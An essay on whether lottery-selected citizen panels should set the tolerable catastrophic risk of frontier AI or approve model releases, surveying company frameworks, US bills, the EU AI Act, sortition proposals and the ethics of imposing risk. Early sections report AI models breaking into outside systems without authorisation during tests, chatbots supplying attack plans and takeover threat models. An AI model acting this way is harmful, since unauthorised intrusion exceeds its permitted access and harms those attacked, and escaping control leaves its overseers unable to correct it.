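# Citizens chosen by lot as judges of acceptable AI risk and of frontier model releases

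## Who decides now how much risk a frontier AI model may carry

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a few other companies build such models, and each decides for itself when to release a new one to people outside the company. No US federal statute requires a developer to get anyone else's approval first. Some political theorists and technologists think ordinary citizens chosen by lot should make this decision, or should decide the broader question of how much risk from AI a society should bear.

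The risk at issue is catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or worse, up to human extinction. Such harm could come from misuse. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, reports that investigators from the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, posed as attackers and got usable plans for bombings and attacks on the electricity grid from four leading chatbots, in less than 12 hours each time. It could also come from loss of control, where a model acts against its developer's intentions and people cannot stop it. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, has warned of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to 12 months, according to Kornbluh. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that Anthropic told prospective investors its technology could pose "catastrophic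 or existential risks to humanity".

*Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and the Australian government, and that Anthropic found four cases of its own models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation. None of these intrusions was a catastrophe, and forecasts of takeover rest more on judgement than on measurement. But Anthropic's four cases happened during security tests, so some of the danger arises before release, while a developer is still testing a model or using it internally.

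### How a panel chosen by lot works

Sortition means choosing the members of a public body by lottery. Ancient Athens filled its council, its courts and most of its public offices this way, and the trial jury retains part of the practice. Since the 1970s, organisers have revived it for policy questions. A citizens' jury is traditionally smaller and shorter than a citizens' assembly, though usage varies, and "citizen panel" covers both.

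Climate Assembly UK, which six committees of the House of Commons commissioned in 2019, followed the usual steps. The organisers posted invitations to 30,000 randomly chosen households, and about 1,700 people volunteered. A second lottery among them selected just over 100 members who together resembled the population in age, sex, ethnicity, education, region and attitude to climate change. The second lottery corrects for the traits that organisers measure, but not for whatever led those 1,700 people to volunteer when most of those invited did not.

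The members then met over six weekends in 2020. Specialists and campaigners with differing views advised on the briefing material, so that no side could write it alone. Witnesses gave short talks and took questions. Members then talked in small groups, each with a facilitator to keep anyone from dominating, and finally voted on the options by secret ballot. Their report went to Parliament, which had no obligation to act on it. Most citizen panels are advisory in this way, and a body with legal authority decides what to do with the result.

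### From safety framework to release

The developer currently sets most of the process for releasing a frontier model to the public. That process starts with the company's own safety framework, which lists the dangerous abilities the company looks for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google's the Frontier Safety Framework.

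OpenAI's text of April 2025, for example, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It sets two capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do rather than on how likely harm is. A model that could amplify existing routes to severe harm reaches the "High" threshold and needs safeguards before release. A model that could open up new routes reaches the "Critical" threshold and needs safeguards during development as well.

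Staff test the model against these thresholds. They ask it for help with biological weapons, set it hacking tasks and try to get round its refusals. Outside evaluators from private groups such as METR or from governments may also run tests. In the United States, the government's testers work in a Commerce Department centre that many people still call CAISI, although the administration has renamed it. Kornbluh describes its testing regime as voluntary and secret, and puts its budget at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends overseeing drugs. A developer that takes part voluntarily can bargain over what the testers see and how long they have.

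Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects. A board committee oversees the process. Outside evaluators can find and report problems, but the executives make the final decision.

### Where the judgement of value comes in

Much of this is engineering. For example, whether a model can find an unknown flaw in a piece of software is a question of fact. But OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and no test can determine what is sufficient.

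A little notation makes the gap visible. Let *p* be the probability that releasing a model leads to a catastrophe. Tests, incident reports and expert argument all bear on *p*, however roughly. To decide, a company also needs *p\**, the highest value of *p* it is prepared to tolerate. On the simplest rule, which compares expected harm with expected benefit, the company releases the model if *p* × *H* < *B*, where *H* is the size of the harm and *B* the benefit of release. That gives *p\** = *B*/*H*. To fill in *B* and *H*, somebody has to put lives, medical advances and profits on a single scale. The rule also takes no notice of who gains and who might die. A person who thinks that extinction is not the sort of thing to trade against benefits will reject the rule altogether and set *p\** far lower, perhaps at zero. Two people can therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about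 release. (Whether anyone should write *p\** down as a number in advance is a separate dispute.)

The earlier decision about which harms to count requires the same kind of judgement, because no experiment shows which definition of catastrophic risk is correct. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, far below OpenAI's threshold of thousands of people. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws count only harm from a single incident, while a federal draft bill dropped that condition. A model that contributed to many deaths in small, separate events could therefore meet the federal definition but not the state one.

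Competition also affects how much risk companies accept. In the 2025 framework OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it announced the change and judged that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully. That policy is defensible, but it makes the public's protection from one company depend partly on the conduct of another. In its filing for a stock market listing, as Kornbluh quotes it, Anthropic warned that the company "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". Lawyers list even unlikely risks in such filings, so this is weak evidence of what Anthropic plans to do, but the company did not promise investors that it would verify a model before deploying it.

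Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly made such a judgement in October 2026. When a Politico interviewer asked how OpenAI's view of new AI rules differed from Anthropic's, he answered, "We believe that the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits and people's agency. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Altman had hacks, scams and misuse in mind, expected the good uses to outweigh them by orders of magnitude, and thought that shutting people out of the technology would itself be a serious harm. He excluded "the really catastrophic risk" from the harms he would accept. In a separate interview with *Fortune*, summarised in Sunil's *Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’* (2026), he called a 10% risk of AI killing people by the end of the decade unacceptable.

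Altman's position is more moderate than the headlines about it suggest, and many people who dislike OpenAI would also accept some scams in exchange for useful software. But Altman did not say where he would draw the line between scams and a 10% chance of mass death, or whether a 1% or 0.1% chance would be acceptable. Under present arrangements, he and a few other executives will decide that in practice, whether or not they ever state a figure. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, objected to "a handful of tech oligarchs" deciding on safety for everyone else.

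### Promises, bills and laws that bear on the choice

The main federal response so far is a promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (President Trump's preferred name for AI). The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and OpenAI's president signed it on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should run internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it acts as its developers intend) during training and deployment. An internal team should check that those controls work, and so should an independent external auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent directors should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes the problems they report.

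Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirement. It also does not address *p\**. An auditor under the third layer can find that a company's controls work as intended without considering whether the company tolerates too much risk.

The signatories have since agreed on dates. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) relays a report that company leaders and the chairs of the White House task force on AI met on December 3 and set an end-of-month deadline for hiring the external auditors. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), adds that the companies are to set up their independent committees and write their control standards by the end of January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. It also reports that nobody has yet fully defined the "key areas" that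 the new controls are to monitor.

Alongside the accord, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) to coordinate testing before release and the reporting of incidents. The companies say they modelled it on FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) argues that the comparison fails on the most important point, because no regulator oversees SAFA, whereas the federal Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA. Austin also objects that nobody elected the people making these choices. Shared standards might still do some good by weakening the excuse that a rival has already cut corners, but the developers would be the ones choosing those standards.

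Three bills in Congress, none of them law, would take the final decision away from the companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) finds that they share a structure in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system of evaluations and the government could block dangerous models. All three would leave stronger state laws in force.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest towards a licence, because a developer would need approval for the particular model before releasing it. Hashim and colleagues remark that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That seems inconsistent with Kornbluh's description of government testing as voluntary, unless developers now treat approval as necessary in practice even though no statute requires it.

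Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and contains no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version, which Trahan introduced with the Republican Jay Obernolte in July, would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, according to Policy Gradients. The revised bill, which Obernolte has not formally joined, drops that provision. Both FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on independent verification organisations for testing.

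The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Testing before internal use matters given where Anthropic's four intrusions took place. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models grow in capability. Emergency powers to halt a model would start almost at once, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem.

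Any such gate also needs staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says of a related proposal that a requirement to test models before release is binding only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. With a budget of $10 million, CAISI could enforce such a requirement only to a limited extent.

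The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, already imposes extra binding duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power on August 2, 2026 to fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

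The Act does not, however, require the Commission to approve a model before release. Developers that sign the accompanying code of practice agree to write their own criteria for acceptable systemic risk, justify them, and go ahead only if the model meets them. Most of the large developers signed it in 2025, but Meta refused. So even in Europe, the developer first judges how much risk is tolerable, and a regulator may object later.

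### The case for experts and elected officials

Societies already have a way to handle dangerous technology that few people understand, so the gap does not by itself justify a lottery. Legislators pass a law, a specialist agency applies it, and courts hear complaints. Aircraft and medicines reach the public this way, and hardly anyone wants a citizen panel to certify an airliner. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block or reverse a release. Senator Mark Kelly's plan, as Kornbluh describes it, would give the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies six months to define levels of AI hazard and the safeguards for each.

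The argument from expertise is strongest on *p*. Even specialists find it difficult to interpret a model's behaviour in tests, and a wrong reading could be fatal. Specialists can also revise a standard faster than a legislature can. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that favours independent verifiers, argues that fixing perfect rules in place will not work because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law.

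Expertise gives no special authority over *p\**, and the case for letting legislators set it rests on elections. Legislators answer to the whole electorate, can weigh AI against everything else a government must pay for or protect, and can attach penalties to what they decide. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, put the claim bluntly in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026): "No industry gets to police itself". Voters can also replace their representatives. They gave Congress to the Democrats in November 2026 and can take it back in two years, but they can't vote out the members of a citizen panel, who go home after the last session.

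It is unclear how well this works for AI. Congress has passed no law on frontier models. Kornbluh wants expert agencies and strong statutes, but concedes that industry capture and slow procedure had already weakened such agencies before the Supreme Court let the president dismiss the heads of most independent ones at will. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary, whom the president appoints and can remove, block a model. That would put a politician in charge of the value judgement, as the democratic argument recommends, but the secretary belongs to the same administration that told the companies in September to police themselves.

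## Proposals to give the decision to citizens chosen by lot

A panel of citizens could take over part of this decision from company executives or a Commerce Secretary. It could set the tolerable level of risk, *p\**, and leave others to measure each model against it. It could decide whether a developer may release a particular model. Or it could choose the values that developers train into their models, such as how far a model should defer to its user. Writers who want AI to be more democratic often treat these powers as one, but a panel could hold any of them without the others. For example, a panel that capped the yearly chance of catastrophe at one in a million might never review a particular model.

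Risk specialists separate the tolerable level of risk from the release decision. In the usual product safety cycle described in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), assessors compare a product's risk with the acceptable level, reduce the risk if it is too high, and assess it again. The release decision comes only once the risk is acceptable. The paper finds that the judgement about overall risk remains underdeveloped for frontier AI, because companies rely on capability thresholds and often leave no margin for errors in their tests. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) had also found that companies used capability thresholds instead of limits on risk itself. A panel that set *p\** would therefore have to produce a figure that companies have mostly avoided stating, while a panel with sign-off on releases would take over a decision that companies already make for every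 new model.

### A global assembly on what AI is for

In May 2023, Sam Altman and the psychologist Gary Marcus both told Congress that AI needed an agency comparable to the Food and Drug Administration. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, published a month later, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) pointed out that neither man had mentioned the public. Hélène Landemore is a political theorist at Yale, Andrew Sorota was then a researcher at the philanthropic initiative Schmidt Futures, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's digital minister.

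One proposal is for a global assembly with local ones alongside it. The global assembly would agree on "the boundaries of A.I." and write a universal bill of rights to guide its development. Local assemblies would turn this into policies for their own political and legal settings. Online platforms would let many more people contribute, and AI tools would help members understand the subject. The United Nations would commission the process, as the most likely source of legitimacy on that scale, but separate groups of stakeholders, including leaders in AI, would design and run it. Former members of citizen panels would also sit on the governing body, with a balance between the global North and South.

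Landemore and colleagues cite as one precedent the Conference on the Future of Europe in 2021–22, where four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens met alongside a multilingual website that five million people visited. That suggests organisers could manage the translation and logistics of a larger assembly, but giving it authority would be harder. They also point to Ireland, where citizens' assemblies on marriage and abortion led to constitutional change, but referendums gave those recommendations their legal force, and the essay names no global equivalent of a referendum. The essay also does not mention a level of risk or ask the assembly to approve models. An assembly that drew "boundaries" could perhaps include a limit on risk among them, but as written, the proposal is closest to giving citizens power over the values that apply to the whole technology, not to one company's model.

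By August 2026, Landemore thought there might not be time to begin with assemblies. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* sets out three tiers that would run at different speeds. In the fastest, AI companies would use their own chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do, what it should never be allowed to do and who should govern it. Within months, AI models would condense the answers into a draft "constitution" for AI, with results broken down by region to keep real disagreements visible.

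In the second tier, people would deliberate online in real time, with AI systems as facilitators. Participants would test the first draft and replace parts of it. In the third and slowest tier, countries and regions would hold local and national citizens' assemblies, ideally combined with referendums. A final global assembly, convened by the UN, could then ratify, amend or replace the earlier text. If time ran out early, the first draft would still be available.

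Only the third tier clearly involves a lottery. The first would collect answers from users of the products who choose to respond, and Landemore does not say how organisers would pick participants for the second. Landemore concedes that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, and that the models summarising the answers have values of their own. *The Economist* compared 25 models with the World Values Survey and found that their values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. The companies' role is perhaps a bigger problem, because they would collect the answers and own the models that summarise them, and the resulting text would apply to their own products. Landemore wants the UN to guarantee that the companies do not end up owning the process, but gives the UN a definite role only in the last tier. When Landemore discussed the plan on the podcast *Scaling Laws* in October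 2026, the episode ended with platform power still among the hard questions.

The essay cites exercises that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have run or funded as evidence that public deliberation can work at scale. The finished constitution would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners invoke, damaging violators' reputations. States or companies that refused to take part might also lose access to joint safety research or to preferential supplies of chips, though a coalition of governments would have to withhold the chips. The comparison also fits badly with Landemore's sense of urgency. The Universal Declaration took decades to gain its influence, whereas Landemore would start with chatbots because the world may not have even a few years. A text of this kind could influence what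 developers train their models to value, but it could hardly stop a dangerous release within months.

### An assembly to set the pace

Dario Amodei called on September 12, 2026 for an easing of the pace at which AI models improve, and Altman agreed within hours. Eleven days later Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argued that the companies cannot simply agree to slow down, because each company and each government fears that its rivals will carry on. (They liken this to a stag hunt, in which everyone does best by cooperating, but only if nobody deserts.)

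Landemore and Tang argue that companies and governments would hold back if they could be sure the others were doing the same. This requires verification and a witness whom every party believes. Outside evaluators could do some of the verification, since Anthropic and OpenAI have promised them access like an employee's. But the companies engage these evaluators and write the risk thresholds used to judge the models. Landemore and Tang do not think this arrangement can reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They instead propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

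An assembly that set the pace of frontier development would not quite be setting a risk limit. If it allowed one new generation of frontier models every two years, testers would have longer to estimate *p* and developers would have longer to reduce it, but nobody would have decided how low *p* must be before the next generation goes ahead. Landemore and Tang describe the goal as a frontier "paced long enough to make safe", and whoever decides what counts as safe is choosing *p\**. If the assembly left that choice to others, it might end up relying on the companies' own thresholds, which Landemore and Tang distrust.

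*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has rejected calls for a slower pace, and quotes the president as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". American officials could at least enforce a limit at home if the SAFE AI Act passed. A global assembly has no inspectors or courts, so it would depend on governments, and to some extent on AI companies, to carry out its decisions.

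A citizens' assembly might still tell politicians something they cannot learn from surveys. Introducing an interview with Tang in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) notes that popular demand for AI regulation has surged, but that polls give only a broad idea of how people would judge particular proposals.

### A council to choose a model's constitution

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, has made a domestic proposal with a more definite means of enforcement. It concerns the documents that developers use to shape a model's character, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. These set out how a model should behave, and the companies train their models to follow them.

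Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, objects that a small number of private employees now write these documents without any formal democratic oversight. Frazier argues that Congress could not fill the gap because much of the country would reflexively reject whatever it chose, and proposes a "People's AI Constitution Council" instead. A lottery would select a representative group of 100 people from across the country, who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing on AI.

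The Council would choose three constitutions from candidates submitted by developers, non-profit groups, universities, and members of the public who gathered 100,000 electronic signatures. CAISI, the government's testing centre, would check that no submission lacked key components or posed undue risks, and would study how models trained under each constitution performed, but it would have no vote. The chosen constitutions would stay in force for two years. If AI capabilities outgrew one of them sooner, CAISI could call the Council back and suggest amendments. Each new Council could keep, amend or replace the constitutions chosen by the last one.

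A developer that did not train a model on one of the three constitutions would be ineligible for the relevant federal contracts. Frazier expects few developers to give up that income, and expects large firms and non-profits to prefer models that meet the same standard. This sanction needs no treaty or new police power, which makes the plan easier to put into practice than a global assembly. But it leaves a large gap, because developers could still sell models trained on other documents to everyone else.

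A constitution might require a model to refuse help with weapons, which would lower *p* if the training worked. But the Council would not set *p\**, the highest *p* the public will accept, and its task does not include discussing it. Releases would not need the Council's approval either. The Council would judge only the constitution, and two models trained on the same constitution can differ greatly in what they can do and in how reliably they follow it. A developer could therefore release a dangerous model trained on an approved constitution. It could also release a model trained on an unapproved one and lose only government sales.

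CAISI's part in the scheme deserves some suspicion. Experts from government and industry would compile the briefing, and CAISI would probably help write and vet it. Unlike the arrangements for Climate Assembly UK, Frazier's sketch gives critics no say in the material. CAISI would also screen the candidates and test the resulting models, which would stretch its small budget further.

A month later, *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?* (Frazier and Reddie, 2026) proposed a more modest role for lotteries in government purchasing. Panels drawn by lot would read a factual record and competing arguments about hypothetical cases, such as whether to declare war, then reach a decision and give their reasons. Each panel would resemble the people affected by a given use of AI, such as the communities that appear before immigration courts for immigration cases. AI models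 would work through the same material and score well if they reached similar outcomes for similar reasons. Officials would give high-scoring models a significant preference when buying.

Frazier and Reddie acknowledge weaknesses in this approach. The score rewards resemblance to the public, so a model that reasons better than the public would score lower. The public also has no single view on abortion or firearms for a model to resemble. On the most specialised subjects, they expect a lay panel to follow whichever expert framing it finds most persuasive, so the score partly measures agreement with the committee that wrote the record. The safety of a frontier model is surely one of those subjects, and the problem would be more serious for a panel that had to approve a release than for one that supplies a benchmark.

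### Who would give a panel sign-off

Hardly anyone has proposed that citizens chosen by lot should approve individual models. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would leave that approval to a regulator. The nearest thing to a panel with that power is a one-sentence hypothetical from Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*. They measure how much power an organisation has handed to a democratic process on a scale from 0 to 5, partly inspired by the levels of automation for self-driving cars. Their worked example concerns rules on persuasion by AI. Applied to the release of a model, the scale would run roughly like this:

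| Level | What the democratic process does | What this would mean for a release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Executives decide alone |
| 1 | Informs | A panel gives its view, and executives make of it what they like |
| 2 | Specifies | The panel's decision takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it under criteria or a procedure fixed beforehand |
| 3 | Binds | The company cannot veto the decision, provided that it is lawful and feasible |
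| 4 | Initiates | A panel with binding power convenes automatically whenever a model meets a set condition |
| 5 | Governs itself | The democratic system also decides when and how panels are to meet |

Ovadya and colleagues suggest that a developer might place its release decisions at level 2 and its specification of how a model should behave at level 4. At level 2 the company could still override a panel that refused a release, but only by following rules it had published or at least set in advance. This would give the panel much more power than an advisory role, but not full sign-off. They also warn against moving up the scale too quickly, since a badly informed or unrepresentative panel could bind everyone to a poor decision. A mistaken release would be harder to undo than a mistaken line in a specification, which is one plausible reason to give the panel less power over releases.

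A proposal's place on the scale also depends heavily on whom its decisions would bind. Frazier's Council would have binding power over federal purchasing, but developers could ignore its decisions. Landemore's global constitution would be at level 1 for every government and company, at least until its reputation grew.

A student design from about 2023 describes a global regulator, the Artificial Intelligence Regulation Authority (AIRA), with a General Assembly of 1,170 members, six from each of 195 countries. Field teams would recruit them at randomly drawn points on a map of population density. Members would meet in person for two weeks, seven hours a day, spending most of the first week learning and most of the second deliberating. Experts could join the discussion but not vote. Rules would pass by a two-thirds majority, and each assembly would have new members.

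The students justify the number of members by saying that 1,067 people are enough to represent the world within a 3% margin of error. That calculation assumes that everyone has the same chance of selection. With six seats for every country, a resident of Tuvalu would be more than 100,000 times as likely to be chosen as a resident of India. The students wanted equal seats to stop the largest countries from dominating, but equal seats are incompatible with the 3% margin of error.

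A committee of 25, rather than the assembly, would judge particular companies and models. The assembly would confirm its members for their expertise by a two-thirds vote. The students rejected a lottery for this committee because it would need efficiency more than deliberation. The committee would check whether companies had complied with the rules and punish those that had not, and disputes would go to international arbitration. The design does not require companies to get approval before a release. Companies would also have to accept AIRA's jurisdiction. The students expect them to do so to win consumers' trust, but a company that meant to break the rules would have the least reason to join.

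Even people who favour sortition tend to leave individual cases to officials or experts. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* lists four tasks for an assembly, including setting limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency and reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately.

Campaign groups mostly want citizens to have a voice in policy that others make. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) offered several templates. In one, partners around the world would hold local dialogues following a common plan and combine the results in a global report. In another, an expert body would pay existing panels to consider AI. A standing climate assembly, for instance, might consider AI's environmental impact. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for which Connected by Data is interim secretariat, wants community assemblies and global deliberation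 to have a central place in international AI governance. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, believes that sortition should underpin the design of AI governance, but lists no active project on the subject.

### What panels on AI have decided so far

No citizen panel is publicly known to have decided whether a developer may release a frontier model or how much catastrophic risk is tolerable. American panels have considered easier questions about AI.

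*Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) describes the US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence, the country's first national assembly on AI governance. A research team randomly selected 40 adults from 21 states. The members met by videoconference over eight days and heard from eight computer scientists and AI ethicists. They considered systems that use browsing and search histories, health records, images of faces and administrative data, so "high risk" did not mean catastrophic.

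Assembly members saw benefits in AI for medical diagnosis and for identifying people, alongside dangers of error, discrimination and lost privacy. More of them would hold developers and deploying organisations accountable for harm than would hold individual users accountable. Most wanted government agencies and courts, not developers, to decide who was responsible. They also agreed that a system that violates people's human or civil rights does serious harm even when it is "technically correct". Developers make the same kind of judgement about which harms count when they define severe harm, so the assembly offers some evidence that lay people can make such judgements, though it doesn't show how they would handle a small probability of mass death.

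By the end, nearly all the members felt informed enough to explain to someone else what AI is and does. Zhang takes this as a sign that ordinary people can learn the subject. This is modest evidence, because people can overestimate what they know, and explaining what AI does is much easier than reading a safety evaluation.

The 2026 assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, had an official sponsor. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, the county took up the question of how its own government should use AI after a local radio station reported that some governments in the state were already using it without clear policies. Forty randomly selected residents met over three weekends. They discussed bias, accuracy, transparency, the environmental footprint of data centres and how AI could make county services more efficient. Together they spent more than 1,000 hours, about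 25 each, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations with strong consensus.

The residents rejected or dropped some 15 proposals, which suggests that they did more than approve a list without scrutiny, although the number of recommendations doesn't measure their quality. New America calls Snohomish the largest US jurisdiction to have held a civic assembly, which can be true only if Zhang's national assembly does not count, presumably because no government convened it. The county can change how its own staff use AI, which is what its residents discussed, but it has no say over when OpenAI or Anthropic releases its next model.

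## The argument that people must consent to a catastrophic risk imposed on them

Almost no one, including the residents of Snohomish County, has a say over when a frontier model comes out. Tristan Harris, a long-standing critic of technology companies, objects to this on grounds of consent. In Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires*, the columnist Steven Boykey Sidley quotes Harris as saying that the heads of the leading AI companies see a 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity and are willing to take the bet, and as asking, "Did they ask us?"

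An argument from this complaint to citizen panels goes like this:

1. Imposing a grave risk on people wrongs them unless they agree to it.
2. Frontier AI imposes such a risk on everyone.
3. Nobody can gather everyone's individual agreement.
4. A panel chosen by lot can agree on the public's behalf.
5. So a panel should decide.

A patient can refuse an operation that every doctor recommends. By this argument, the public would have the same kind of right to refuse AI risks even if it judged them badly, so a panel need not be wiser than a regulator. But the patient decides only for themselves, while a panel of a hundred strangers would decide for everyone else too. The argument fails unless there is some reason to count the panel's agreement as each person's own.

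### Whether a risk that harms nobody can wrong anyone

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and no catastrophe followed. Suppose the release had carried a real chance of one. Since none occurred, it is not obvious that the company would have wronged anybody.

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson discussed a case which suggests that putting someone at risk might violate their rights even if it does them no harm. In the version given in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* (Smith, 2024), A puts a bullet in one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at B, who is asleep, and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and B never finds out. Even so, A could not justify the act by the pleasure it gave, a bystander could have used force to stop it, and the state could punish A for it. Acts that violate a right usually have these features. Since A did B no harm,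 the natural explanation is that people have a right not to be put at such risk.

However, a right against every risk would forbid ordinary activities. Making toast carries a chance, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills the neighbour, and driving carries a much larger chance of killing someone. In *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, Holm (2016) considers two ways to avoid this problem. One is to set a threshold below which a risk violates no right, and the other is to give up the claim that rights are absolute.

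Robert Nozick saw in 1974 that a threshold is hard to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk quotes his reason, which is that a tradition where stealing even a penny violates someone's rights sets no minimum size for theft, so a minimum probability of death looks arbitrary. In one of Smith's examples, the limit is one in 500,000, and A picks at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. The chance of killing B is one in 600,000, which is below the limit, but it is still wrong for A to pull the trigger.

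In another example, from the philosopher David McCarthy, someone can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, giving one neighbour a one-in-a-thousand chance of being poisoned, or in a river, giving each of a million people a one-in-a-million chance. A limit on each person's risk set between those two figures would rule out only the pond, although dumping in the river has about a 63% chance of poisoning somebody.

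In an extinction, everyone dies, so the chance that somebody dies equals the chance that any given person does. A limit on individual risk could still allow too much risk overall. A one-in-a-million risk sounds tolerable to one person, but the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) calculates in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone means 8,000 expected deaths. He gives that figure serious weight but doesn't treat it as decisive, because decision theorists disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms.

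McCarthy would keep the right against all risks and let good reasons override it. Someone who grabs another person's medicine to stay alive permissibly infringes a property right, and on this view the toast-maker does something similar. Smith replies that a right must be worth very little if a wish for toast can outweigh it. Smith's own test is whether the harm would need a special explanation if it happened. A fatal toaster fire would need one, such as faulty wiring, but a shot from a randomly chosen revolver would not, because the bullet had to be somewhere.

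How Smith's test applies to AI depends on the main dispute among specialists. Häggström argues that a very capable AI may develop its own goals unless its developers align it with human values, and that it would then be likely to seek resources and protect itself whatever those goals are. If he is right, a takeover would need no more special explanation than the revolver going off, and exposing people to even a small probability of one would violate their rights. Someone who thinks a takeover would require a long run of improbable failures will class it with the toaster fire.

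Other philosophers ask which rules for taking risks people could reasonably reject. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) considers a principle that lets risky projects go ahead once those in charge have taken a certain level of care. Anyone badly hurt despite the precautions has an obvious reason to reject it, but people who benefit from such projects have a reason to reject anything stricter. An airline might satisfy a principle like this without getting consent from the people under its flight paths. A developer would also have to take enough care, and Anthropic's warning to investors that it might deploy models it could not adequately verify suggests that it might not.

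Johann Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, assesses each person's objection to a risk before anyone knows who will be hurt, and discounts it by the probability of harm. In one case, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of escaping unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. On this view, choosing the second vaccine can be justified to each child because it gives each of them better prospects, even though about 1,000 will die.

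By this reasoning, a developer could impose a risk without asking anyone, as long as the gamble was good for everyone exposed. That condition would be hard to meet for AI, because a 75-year-old with cancer might benefit from getting new drugs sooner even at a 1% risk of extinction, while a healthy ten-year-old probably would not. A research project at Stockholm University argues that the strength of a person's right against a risk also depends on that person's own attitude to risk. If so, two people with identical prospects could have different claims against the same release.

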